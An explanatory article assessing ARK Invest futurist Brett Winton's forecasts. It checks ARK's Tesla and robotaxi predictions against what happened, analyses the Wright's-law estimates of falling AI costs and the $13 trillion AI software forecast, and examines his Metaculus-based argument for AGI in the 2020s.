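# Brett Winton's forecasts of AI-driven economic growth and early AGI

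## Who is Brett Winton, and how have ARK's earlier forecasts turned out?

Brett Winton is the chief futurist of ARK Invest, an American asset manager that Cathie Wood founded in 2014 to invest in what the firm calls disruptive innovation. He forecasts how new technologies will change costs, markets and whole economies, usually about five years ahead, and his most ambitious forecasts concern artificial intelligence (AI). Wood, ARK's chief executive and chief investment officer, also makes forecasts, as do analysts such as Tasha Keeney, who has led the firm's work on the carmaker Tesla.

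Winton has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT. Before ARK he was lead analyst in a group researching strategic change at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Brett Winton*. He directed ARK's research from the firm's first year and oversaw all of its forecasts. On 7 September 2022 ARK named him its first chief futurist, to study how five groups of technologies (AI, robotics, energy storage, genomic sequencing and blockchain) speed one another's growth (ARK Invest, 2022). Chen (2022), in *Cathie Wood’s Ark has a new plan*, quoted the Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas, who called this a "new kind of flashy title" but also saw it as a sign that Winton would probably succeed Cathie Wood. Winton still held the post in October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Winton Sees Bitcoin (BTC) as a Hedge Amid AI Capital Demand* (2026) reported his views on Bitcoin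 and data centers.

Winton expects the cost of creating and running AI models to keep falling steeply, and the market for AI software to become many times larger than today's software industry. He has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the broad range of intellectual work that people do, could arrive in the 2020s. To support this, he has cited the community forecast on Metaculus, a public site that combines many people's predictions. He also expects the world's annual real GDP growth, which is adjusted for inflation, to rise from about 3% to more than 7% by 2030. He makes these arguments on X, on ARK's podcast *FYI* and its *Brainstorm* series, and in outside interviews such as RiskReversal Pod's *The Ark Of The AI Universe Is Long* (2025). They also appear in Big Ideas, the research report that ARK has published every year since 2017. His section of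 ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) presents AI as the most important catalyst among the five technologies.

### ARK's method and its commercial interest

ARK's analysts start with the cost of a technology. They often rely on Wright's law, the rule that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They extend the cost curve about five years, estimate how much people would buy at the lower price, and use those sales estimates to value particular companies. ARK publishes much of this research and discloses the trades of its actively managed exchange-traded funds (ETFs).

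ARK also sells funds that hold the companies it expects to gain. In mid-2026 Tesla made up about 10% of its flagship fund, the ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK). The fund's ten largest holdings also included the medical-data company Tempus AI, the chipmaker AMD and SpaceX, according to Greengold of the fund-research firm Morningstar in *ARK Innovation ETF ARKK*. Another fund, the ARK Venture Fund, owns stakes in private companies. Winton sits with Wood and Charlie Roberts on the committee that runs it, according to ARK Invest's *How big is the VC team at ARK?* At the top of the fund's marketing page, *ARK Venture Fund*, ARK Invest advertises exposure to SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Databricks. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic together made up 26% of the fund at the end of May 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Cathie Wood's Ark Venture Fund Is Sitting on SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic*. SpaceX counts as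 an AI holding because it has merged with xAI, which develops the Grok models.

ARK's income depends on how much money its funds hold, so it gains when investors believe that the companies it invests in will grow quickly. In an April 2024 interview about ARK's new stake in OpenAI, Winton told Fortune (2024) that companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, would be worth $16 trillion by 2030. Wood's growth forecasts also support the case for investing. ARK Invest's market commentary *Q2 2026* (2026) says that faster growth and lower inflation together create "a fertile environment for outsized investment returns".

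None of this makes the forecasts wrong. Someone who sincerely expected AI to transform the economy would buy much the same shares, and ARK tells readers that it may own shares in the companies it discusses. ARK's interests probably have more effect on which forecasts it publicises, since a firm with these products has little reason to promote a forecast that AI will disappoint. ARK's trades also don't always follow its public advice. Lange (2026), in *Cathie Wood Says Follow the AI Agents*, compared Wood's recommendation with ARK's regulatory filings and found that the firm had sold its holdings in some companies tied to AI agents. The German article *NVIDIA-Aktie vor den Zahlen verkauft* (2026) reported that in November 2026 ARK sold shares in the AI chipmaker Nvidia and bought shares in SpaceX.

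### The Tesla price targets

ARK's reputation rests largely on one forecast. In February 2018, with Tesla shares at about $350 and no other analyst's target above $500, Wood predicted that they would reach $4,000 within five years. Benzinga quotes her as saying that if Tesla failed to become more than an electric car maker, the shares would be worth $600. On 7 January 2021 they closed at $816, equivalent to $4,080 before the five-for-one stock split in 2020. Fox (2021) noted in *ARK's Cathie Wood made a monster call in 2018* that the shares had reached her target two years early.

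ARK's price forecast was right, but the reasoning behind it had not proved correct. In January 2021, Tesla was still an electric carmaker with no self-driving taxis, or robotaxis. By Wood's own account, a Tesla without robotaxis should have been worth about $600 a share, and investors were paying almost seven times as much.

ARK's next major Tesla target turned out similarly. In early 2020, ARK gave a 50% chance to a share price of $7,000 in 2024, and 25% each to a bear case of $1,500 and a bull case of $15,000. Even the bear case implied that Tesla would sell 3.2 million vehicles in 2024, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *ARK Invest thinks Tesla has a 50% chance of reaching $7,000*. Tesla delivered about 1.8 million that year, yet its shares ended the year only 13% below the $7,000 target, after adjusting for the 2020 split and a three-for-one split in 2022.

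| Target set in | Price and year | After both splits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $4,000 by 2023 | $267 | Reached in January 2021 |
| Early 2020 | $7,000 by 2024 | $467 | Briefly passed in December 2024; about $404 at year-end |
| March 2021 | $3,000 by 2025 | $1,000 | About $450 at the end of 2025 |
| 2022 | $4,600 by 2026 | $1,533 | Falls due at the end of 2026 |
| April 2023 | $2,000 by 2027 | $2,000 | Not yet due |
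| June 2024 | $2,600 by 2029 | $2,600 | Not yet due |

ARK's 2025 target for Tesla was clearly wrong, at more than twice the actual share price. Bloomberg estimated in *Cathie Wood’s Ark Has a New Price Target for Tesla* that the target would have valued the company at almost $3 trillion. Tully (2021) pointed out in *TSLA at $3,000* that Tesla would have to become the most valuable and highest-earning company on earth within four years.

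ARK's bear case for Tesla also changed. In 2018 it assumed no robotaxis, but by June 2024 it assumed that they would work and valued the stock at $2,000 a share. Keeney's team told readers that without a robotaxi network its $2,600 target would fall to about $350, Fortune (2024) reported, but called that outcome unlikely and left it out of the published range. About 87% of the target therefore depended on a business that barely existed, and the range between ARK's low and high cases did not reflect that dependence.

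### Robotaxis on the road

Robotaxis are a more direct test of ARK's method than share prices, because ARK was forecasting a technology and its adoption. In March 2021, ARK estimated a 50% chance that Tesla would achieve fully autonomous driving within five years. In June 2025, Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. By then, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless rides in several American cities.

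A single forecast of 50% cannot be badly wrong either way, but the schedule that ARK's valuations depended on can be judged, and it has slipped. ARK expected robotaxi income to lift Tesla's share price to $3,000 by 2025, but that income had hardly begun by the end of the year. Driverless taxis did become a real business, though another company achieved this before Tesla, which ARK had made its largest holding.

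ARK's forecast of the robotaxi market is even harder to reconcile with events. In 2023 Wood and ARK put robotaxi revenue at $8 trillion to $10 trillion by 2030, according to EVANNEX's *Why ARK Predicts Tesla Stock to Hit $2,000 By 2027*. At $20 a ride, the lower figure means 400 billion rides a year, or about one a week for every person alive. Winton has argued that robotaxis could charge less than the running cost of a private car and still make a profit, but lower fares would mean even more rides were needed to reach the same revenue. Reaching even a tenth of that volume by 2030 would take an enormous number of vehicles and permission to run them in most of the world's large cities.

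### Fund returns and Morningstar's criticism

ARKK's investors did extremely well for several years. The fund gained 152.5% in 2020, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 18.4%. According to ARK Invest's fact sheet for that year, ARKK returned an average of 45.4% a year over five years, enough to multiply an investment by six and a half, while the index doubled.

Most of the money in ARK's funds arrived in 2020 and 2021, when investors put in an estimated $29.2 billion. In 2022 those funds lost between 34.1% and 67.5% of their value. Morningstar (2024) estimated that ARK's funds had cost their shareholders $14.3 billion over ten years, more than twice as much as any other fund family, with ARKK responsible for about half. A later ranking, which The Daily Upside covered, still placed ARK first, at over $13 billion. Because these totals are in dollars, they reflect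 the bad timing of ARK's customers as well as ARK's choice of shares. Someone who bought ARKK in 2015 fared much better than someone who bought at the peak in early 2021.

Morningstar also objected to how ARK managed the fund, and in March 2022 it cut ARKK to its lowest rating. Its analyst Robby Greengold noted that ARK had gone from 60 stocks to 35 within a year, that many of the remaining companies were unprofitable and tended to fall together, and that the firm had no risk-management staff (*Morningstar Downgrades ‘ARKK’ To Lowest Rating*, 2022). Greengold was milder in 2026. He judged ARK's broad calls on AI, biotechnology and robotics "often" correct in direction, but saw no strong ability to pick the biggest winners while controlling the risks.

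ARK argues that it invests for about five years, so one terrible year proves little about a five-year forecast. That is reasonable, but Morningstar looked at ten years, twice ARK's horizon. Wood also blames three years of inflation and high interest rates for the weakness of innovative companies, according to Oninvest's *Cathie Wood*. Rates do matter, because a company whose profits lie far in the future loses more of its present value when they rise.

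The third quarter of 2026 complicates that second explanation. The US Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time since 2023, and the yield on ten-year government bonds climbed to 5.29%. ARKK gained 10.4% that quarter, against 2.3% for the S&P 500. ARK Invest Europe's *Q3 2026* (2026) describes the higher rates as a sign of stronger growth. The two accounts are compatible, since rates can rise because of inflation in one period and growth in another. But an explanation that fits both a collapse and a rally is little help in judging the next forecast.

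ARKK returned 15.75% over the first nine months of 2026, according to Buyside Digest's *Hedge Fund Database* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 4.3% in the first quarter, as ARK Invest (2026) reported, then gained 15.2% and 2.3% in the next two, for a nine-month return of about 13%. ARKK had trailed the index at the end of June, up about 5% against 10%, but finished the third quarter about three percentage points ahead. AI shares then sold off in November. Investors put billions into three ARK funds during the slump and withdrew billions soon afterwards, according to the German report *Auffällige ETF-Geldströme* (2026), so ARKK's lead may not have lasted.

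### What this record says about forecasts of AI and GDP

ARK's share-price forecasts are the least useful part of its record for judging Winton's forecasts of economic growth, because share prices swing with investors' moods in a way that world output does not. Tesla's shares hit one of ARK's targets and nearly hit another even though the business fell far short of what ARK had assumed. If ARK gets no credit for that, it should not take all the blame when a share price goes the other way.

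ARK's robotaxi forecasts are a closer parallel to Winton's growth forecast. They assume that a technology works, its cost falls, people adopt it in huge numbers and trillions of dollars in revenue follow. Winton's growth forecast makes the same assumptions about the whole economy, with the same deadline of 2030. ARK was right that driverless taxis would come, but it expected the step from working vehicles to mass use to happen much too quickly, and that step matters most for GDP.

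AI may move through that step faster, since a software company does not have to build a car for every few customers. Winton said in 2024 that foundation models were improving even faster than ARK had anticipated. According to ARK, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about six months to mid-2026. That is extremely fast growth for a company, but the total is still less than 0.05% of world output.

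It would also be unfair to blame Winton for the whole record. He oversaw the forecasts from 2018 to early 2022 as director of research, but Wood and Keeney publicly authored the Tesla targets, and the last two targets came after he had changed jobs. Most of the six targets also depend on the same assumption, that Tesla's robotaxis would arrive soon, so they are not six separate tests. They give good reason to suspect that ARK's dates for mass adoption are too early, but they are too few and too similar to show by how many years.

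## Why does Winton expect AI to become so cheap, and what does he think follows?

Winton's AI forecasts, like much of ARK's research, start from Wright's law, which has this formula:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, which is the rate Our World in Data gives for solar panels over more than four decades. At that rate, if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51 and the thousandth about $11. Each further 20% cut requires cumulative output to double again, so costs keep falling quickly only while production keeps growing quickly.

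Moore's law, by contrast, predicts that the number of transistors on a chip will double every 18 months to two years, however many chips manufacturers sell. In *Wright's Law*, an episode of ARK's podcast that followed his 2019 article *Moore's Law Isn't Dead: It's Wrong*, Winton argued for counting units produced instead of years. Wood drew the same distinction on a panel in May 2026, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026).

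The two laws give the same forecast when production grows by a steady percentage each year, but differ when growth speeds up or slows down. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both against other proposed rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2012). Wright's law matched past progress best, with Moore's law close behind, according to MIT News. ARK's choice of Wright's law is therefore reasonable, though it gives the firm little advantage over someone who simply extends a trend.

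### What ARK counts as production

AI has no obvious unit to count, since a developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing. ARK's Frank Downing chose computing power. *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (Downing, 2022) defines a relative compute unit as the performance of one K80, a chip that Nvidia released in 2014. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, counts as 587 units. Downing estimated that a unit, including power and cooling, cost $11,408 on the K80 and $59 on the H100. Costs fell by 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative units, or 48% a year, compared with about 30% a year under Moore's law.

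This choice of unit makes the evidence for Wright's law look stronger than it is, because a faster chip both lowers the cost per unit and raises the number of units made. Suppose Nvidia sold the same number of chips every year at the same price, but each year's chip was twice as fast. The cost per unit would halve each year while the cumulative total roughly doubled. ARK's chart would then show a 50% fall in cost per doubling, even though Nvidia was making no more chips. The curve fairly summarizes how fast AI hardware has improved, but it is weak evidence that higher output caused the improvement.

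### Training costs

Better algorithms also make training cheaper, because models need less computation to reach the same performance. In the AI section of ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), Downing and Jozef Soja expected hardware costs to fall 53% a year and algorithms to cut training costs by a further 47%. Together, these would leave about 25% of the original cost after a year (47% of 53%), so they forecast that training costs would fall 75% a year through 2030.

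ARK had raised this figure over time. *Productivity Gains Could Propel The AI Software Market To $14 Trillion* (Summerlin, 2022) put it at about 60% a year. In Big Ideas 2023, Will Summerlin and Downing put it at 70%. They cited the fall in the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

In his own section of Big Ideas 2024, Winton forecasts that training costs will fall more than 40,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, far more than a decline of 70% a year would produce.

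| Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over seven years |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 4,600-fold |
| 75% | About 16,400-fold |
| 78% | About 40,000-fold |

Winton's figure therefore requires a fall of about 78% a year. His figure is more than twice the total produced by Downing and Soja's rate in the same report. The gap between the two rates looks small in any one year but becomes large when compounded over seven years, and no one can forecast the rate to within three percentage points.

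Independent estimates suggest that Winton's rate is plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. At these rates, algorithms alone would cut costs by 65% to 75% a year, well above the 47% that ARK assumed. A threefold gain combined with hardware that gets only 30% cheaper each year would cut training costs by about 77% a year.

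Hardware prices may be falling more slowly than ARK expected. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, Downing's 2022 curve implies that prices fall about 46% a year. For prices to fall 53% a year, cumulative output would have to triple every year.

An estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, is far higher than any of ARK's. The estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training computation. A 60-fold annual gain would make Winton's forecast much too cautious. But developers who are catching up can train small models on the output of larger ones, so some of their savings depend on another company having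 already paid for a more expensive model.

### The cost of running a model

Inference cost, the cost of running a finished model, has fallen even faster. In *AI Productivity*, their section of Big Ideas 2026, Downing and Soja (2026) tracked the price of models that scored above 50 on a coding index. In April 2025, one such model, OpenAI's o3, cost $3.50 per million tokens. By December, another, DeepSeek V3.2, cost $0.32, or 91% less.

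Their chart of nine benchmarks shows annual price falls ranging from 58% to 99.7%, with a median of 95%. The range is wider than the percentages suggest, since a 58% fall divides the price by 2.4 and a 99.7% fall divides it by more than 300. ARK's speakers have quoted different parts of this range. Downing cited a 99% fall in *AI Infrastructure*, an ARK Invest talk on Big Ideas 2026, while Wood said "up to 95 percent" in May.

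Epoch AI found a similar spread in its own data, with prices for a fixed level of performance falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, or 97.5%. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

ARK's price per token can overstate the savings, because a cheaper model may use many more tokens to finish the same task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites a study by Erol that measured the cost of a correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. A cheap model can also match an older one on a well-known test and still be worse at everyday work.

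The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed capability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or roughly 66% a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. The models in each tier also improved over time, which this kind of price index leaves out.

### Why total spending keeps rising

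Cheaper AI has not meant smaller bills for AI companies. Soja said in ARK Invest's *AI Productivity*, a talk on the 2026 charts, that the price of the best models had stayed "relatively stable" while the previous year's level of performance had become over 90% cheaper. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Each new generation of models takes more computing power to develop, and customers use far more computing power once it is on sale.

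When something gets cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI, and ARK relies on the same effect. Winton expected total AI capability to grow 600,000-fold from 2023 to 2030. With a 40,000-fold fall in cost, that implies about 15 times as much spending.

Demand could also slow the fall in prices for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Wright's law describes how costs fall, but a seller without enough computing power to meet demand has little reason to pass the savings on to customers.

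### The $13 trillion software forecast

In his section of Big Ideas 2024, Winton forecasts the size of the market that cheap AI will create. In this forecast, half of all knowledge workers (such as programmers, accountants and lawyers) use AI software by 2030, which raises their productivity ninefold on average. Their employers pay software companies 10% of the gain. AI software sales reach $13 trillion a year, supported by $1.3 trillion of spending on hardware.

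Downing and Soja's table in the same report reveals the wage base. It gives $13 trillion for an average productivity "uplift" of 4.5, which is half of nine, when software companies capture 10% of the value. Dividing $130 trillion by 4.5 gives wages of about $29 trillion. That is close to the $32 trillion of knowledge-worker salaries in ARK Invest's *FYI* podcast notes from 2023, and to Soja's 2026 estimate of about $30 trillion. The forecast is therefore:

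$29 trillion × ½ × 9 × 10% ≈ $13 trillion

This appears to count some existing output as a gain. A worker who produces nine times as much as before has added eight times the old output, so multiplying by eight would give about $11.6 trillion. The two figures agree only if ARK means output rises to ten times its old level.

The size of the gain is a much bigger difficulty. If $13 trillion is 10% of it, half of the world's knowledge workers would have to add about $130 trillion of value a year, more than the world's 2023 GDP of roughly $106 trillion.

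ARK partly answers this in a note to another chart in Winton's section, on the economic impact of major technologies, where it says that the AI estimate includes consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If AI makes legal advice almost free, clients may benefit enormously while the measured output of law firms barely changes. A gain of $130 trillion would therefore not have to appear in GDP, which matters for Winton's forecast of 7% growth.

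But consumer surplus makes the revenue forecast harder to defend. Ten percent of a ninefold gain is 90% of a worker's pay, so an employer would spend about $54,000 a year on AI software for someone earning $60,000. ChatGPT Plus, the subscription in Soja's example, costs $240 a year. An employer could afford $54,000 by selling most of the extra output or by cutting its wage bill. If competition forces the employer to pass the gain to customers through lower prices, it can't also pay that money to its software supplier.

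ARK has reached almost the same total from very different assumptions.

| ARK authors and year | Annual productivity gain in 2030 | Share paid for software | Software forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summerlin, 2022 | $56 trillion | 25% | $14 trillion |
| Summerlin and Downing, 2023 | About $200 trillion if everyone adopts AI | 10% | Up to $14 trillion |
| Winton; Downing and Soja, 2024 | About $130 trillion | 10% | $13 trillion |
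| Downing and Soja, 2026 | $22 trillion, $57 trillion or $117 trillion | 10% | $3.4 trillion, $7 trillion or $13 trillion |

Between 2022 and 2024, ARK more than doubled the gain and cut the software companies' share by more than half, but the total hardly changed. This gives some reason to suspect that the analysts chose the inputs with a rough answer in mind. The 2026 version is more cautious. Downing and Soja forecast $13 trillion only in their fastest scenario, and that total includes the $1.43 trillion the world already spends on software. Soja described the $7 trillion case as the midpoint.

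### Revenue, adoption and productivity so far

ARK's hardware forecast is on track so far. Downing put spending on data center systems (servers, storage and networking) at nearly $500 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $1.4 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, though that can include buildings and power as well as computers.

Software revenue has much further to go. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion*. You and Bye (2026) reported in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August. Their combined annualized revenue was about $105 billion, less than 1% of $13 trillion. Adding other companies' AI software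 revenue would not close the gap.

To reach $13 trillion by mid-2030, that $105 billion would have to grow about 3.3-fold every year for four years. OpenAI's revenue has just tripled in a year and Anthropic's has grown even faster, so this can't be ruled out. But according to You and Bye, tech companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. Four more years at OpenAI's recent pace would bring the two companies' combined revenue to about $8.5 trillion, nearly six times what the world now spends on all software.

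The easiest part of the forecast to believe is that half of knowledge workers will adopt AI. According to ARK figures that ForkLog reported in 2026, AI reached 20% penetration within three years, about twice as fast as the internet. But getting people to use AI at all is much easier than getting them to use it for most of their job.

Winton's ninefold gain requires the second kind of use. In Summerlin's 2022 table, a worker can produce twice as much if AI does half of the job, and four times as much if it does three-quarters. By the same rule, a ninefold gain requires AI to do 89% of the work. The worker must then get through nine times as much of the remaining 11%, which may include checking the AI's output, talking to clients and making decisions. If AI did 80% of the work, output would rise only fivefold.

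Measured gains are much smaller. Big Ideas 2024 itself cited studies in which consultants worked 1.25 times as fast with AI and programmers completed coding tasks 2.2 times as fast. In a 2026 talk, Soja used an OpenAI study to estimate that the average knowledge worker using ChatGPT saves about 50 minutes a day. That is enough to raise output in an eight-hour day by about 12%.

These averages partly reflect older tools. Downing and Soja noted that in 2025 alone, the tasks that AI agents could complete reliably grew from six minutes of human work to 31. The heaviest users also seem to be gaining more. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This fourfold rise is in one kind of output, among programmers who build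 AI tools for a living. Winton's forecast requires more than twice that increase across all the work of half the world's knowledge workers.

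## How did Winton get from Metaculus forecasts to AGI in the 2020s?

A ninefold gain would be easier to believe if AI could do nearly everything that knowledge workers do. Winton's main evidence that AI this capable could arrive in the 2020s comes from two Metaculus questions. Each community forecast's median is the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

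The harder question is when someone will announce the first "general AI system". To qualify, a single system must pass four tests, most of which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it with difficult questions. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and solve programming problems on the first attempt. When connected to suitable robotic hardware, it must also follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent.

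The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), does not require a robot. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a weakly general system should be able to do tasks that are easy for a typical college graduate. For example, it must solve the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture. It must also explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game.

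According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, the harder definition is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most office work years before it could build the required model car. But a system could also pass every test without being able to carry out a long project or produce a new scientific idea. Winton's software forecast depends far more on AI being able to carry out long projects than on it being able to build model cars.

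### The May 2022 exchange

Winton wrote on Twitter in May 2022 that the expected time to AGI had fallen by 60% to 70% in two months. TipRanks reported that Winton blamed "chaotic macroeconomic conditions" for the fall. TipRanks probably misread him, since a bad economy is no reason to expect AGI sooner.

Wood replied on 22 May that ARK should share more of its AGI research. She wrote that breakthroughs in AGI could raise GDP growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50% within 6 to 12 years. The Deep Dive (2022) collected the reactions, which were mostly scornful. One reader asked how AGI would double all productivity every two years. Another pointed out that GDP can grow that fast during hyperinflation, if nobody adjusts for rising prices. Several brought up ARK's poor returns that year.

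Wood later explained where her dates came from in an interview reported in *ARK's Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade* (Bell, 2022). She said new models from OpenAI and Google had cut the projected wait for AGI from 30–50 years to 6–12. She admitted her growth figure sounded implausible, but said ARK's Tesla forecasts had once sounded just as far-fetched.

Both ARK forecasters were probably quoting the easier question. About a year before The Decoder's article, its median was October 2042, and by 31 October 2022 it was 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The wait therefore fell by 70%, from about 20 years to about six. The harder question doesn't fit a 60% fall. ARK's later chart shows a wait of 34 years in May 2022, so the fall would have had to start from 85 years, but the chart shows 50 years in 2020.

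Wood applied a date for weak AI to the effects of a much stronger kind. A program that can pass a school math test and finish a video game would not, by itself, make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

Wood's growth figure also changed when Bell's headline reported it as a 50% rise in GDP over a decade, which is only about 4% a year. Growth of 50% a year for ten years would make the economy 58 times as large. The 35 people who forecast growth on Metaculus for the five years after AGI gave a median of 7.4% a year, far below Wood's range and close to the 7% that Winton forecasts for 2030.

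Some AI researchers were just as excited that month. Google's DeepMind had presented Gato, a single system that could perform 604 tasks. Its research director Nando de Freitas declared "The Game is Over!", meaning that researchers only needed to make existing methods bigger and better. But he answered "Far still" when someone asked how close Gato was to passing a real Turing test.

### The chart in Big Ideas 2024

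Winton made the argument more carefully in his section of Big Ideas 2024, under the title "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated". His chart shows how many years away forecasters thought AGI was and labels four AI releases. ARK Invest defines AGI there by the harder Metaculus question, though its summary of that question's tests omits the programming test.

| Release | Expected wait | Implied date of AGI | Time to halve, at the pace since the previous release |
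|---|---|---|---|
| Average before GPT-3 | 80 years | About 2100 | – |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 50 years | 2070 | – |
| Google's LaMDA 2, May 2022 | 34 years | 2056 | 3.5 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 years | 2040 | 7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 years | 2031 | 3 months |

Other records support the ChatGPT figure. On 31 October 2022, the median forecast on the harder question was 2040, 18 years away. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so it can't have caused the drop from 34 years to 18. The labels show what had come out by each date, but a reader could easily mistake them for causes.

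Part of the chart is also an estimate. ARK Invest notes that the green lines show forecasts on an easier question converted into forecasts for the harder one, but it gives no formula. The conversion must make a large difference, because the easier question's median in early 2020 was 2050, 30 years away, while Winton's chart shows an average wait of 80 years before GPT-3. If that average comes from the easier question, it covers only about four months, because Metaculus opened the question in January 2020.

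After GPT-4 the chart splits into two lines. Winton labeled one "If forecast is well-tuned" and the other "If forecast error continues", and printed no arrival date on either. If forecasters were right in March 2023, the wait simply shrinks by a year each year and AGI arrives around March 2031. That is just outside the 2020s. On this definition, then, Winton's case for AGI in the 2020s requires the forecasters to be wrong again, in the same direction as before. (On the easier definition they did expect the 2020s. By the time of The Decoder's article the median had reached January 2026.)

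### Extending the curve

The size of the past error can be turned into a formula. A fall from 50 years to 8 is 2.64 halvings, and it took about 2.8 years, so the expected wait halved about every 1.05 years. If t is the number of years since March 2023, the wait becomes:

years left = 8 × 2^(−t/1.05)

Three more halvings would bring the wait down to one year in spring 2026. The line on Winton's chart seems to land there because the vertical axis ends at one year. Repeated halving never reaches zero, so the date of AGI depends on how short a wait counts as arrival. The wait would fall to one month in early 2030 and to one day in 2035.

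It makes more sense to calculate the date forecasters would give if they followed the curve, by adding the remaining wait to the current date. That date moves earlier until late 2025, when the wait is about a year and a half and the expected date is spring 2027. After that, the wait shrinks more slowly than time passes, so the expected date moves later. A reasonable reading of Winton's second line is therefore AGI in about 2027.

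This date rests on an uneven trend. The wait would have fallen to one year in 2033 at the pace between GPT-3 and LaMDA 2, but by December 2023 at the pace between ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 1.05-year figure averages one slow stretch and two fast ones, and nothing in the chart explains why that average should hold.

Straight lines do reach zero, but they work no better. One online analysis fitted a line to all the Metaculus AGI forecasts, and it reached zero in October 2025. Using only forecasts from 2022 onwards moved that date to 31 October 2023.

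### Should forecasters' past errors be expected to continue?

Winton had good reason to think forecasters were underestimating how fast AI would progress. In under three years, they had moved their AGI dates decades earlier, and other groups made similar mistakes. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python programs until around 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, but it could by 2024 at the latest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier.

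Winton took the error from a public website, so anyone forecasting on Metaculus could see the same history and correct for it. If forecasters expect to cut their estimate from eight years to four over the next year, they should cut it now, because a good forecast already includes the revisions its author can predict. A crowd may correct itself more slowly than its best members would, so some of the error could persist, but there is little reason for it to persist at a constant rate.

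The Metaculus forecast also moved less steadily than the chart suggests, drifting later for much of 2021 before dropping to an earlier date in 2022. Forecasts also depend heavily on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, used the same definition of AGI and gave it only a 25% chance by 2048. Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI, which may be why they expected AGI sooner.

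The Metaculus forecasts made since 2023 allow a direct comparison with Winton's two lines.

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Actual wait | Wait if the March 2023 forecast was right | Wait if the halving had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | June 2033 | 8 years | 5.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 years | 5.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years | 5.0 years | 1.1 years |
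| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4.3 years | 4.7 years | 0.9 years |

The forecast time to AGI stopped halving almost as soon as Winton plotted the trend. According to Metaculus, forecasters in mid-2025 thought AGI was as far away as they had in March 2023. In February 2026 the median forecast was still April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and 80,000 Hours noted that it had moved later by two years over the past year. By mid-2026 the median had moved earlier by almost two and a half years.

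By that point the median was within a few months of the "well-tuned" date of March 2031. This doesn't prove the 2023 forecast was right, since AGI has not arrived and the median could move again. Forecasters still gave a wide range, with a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would come after October 2036. For weakly general AI, the mid-2026 median was September 2027, more than a year and a half later than The Decoder had reported.

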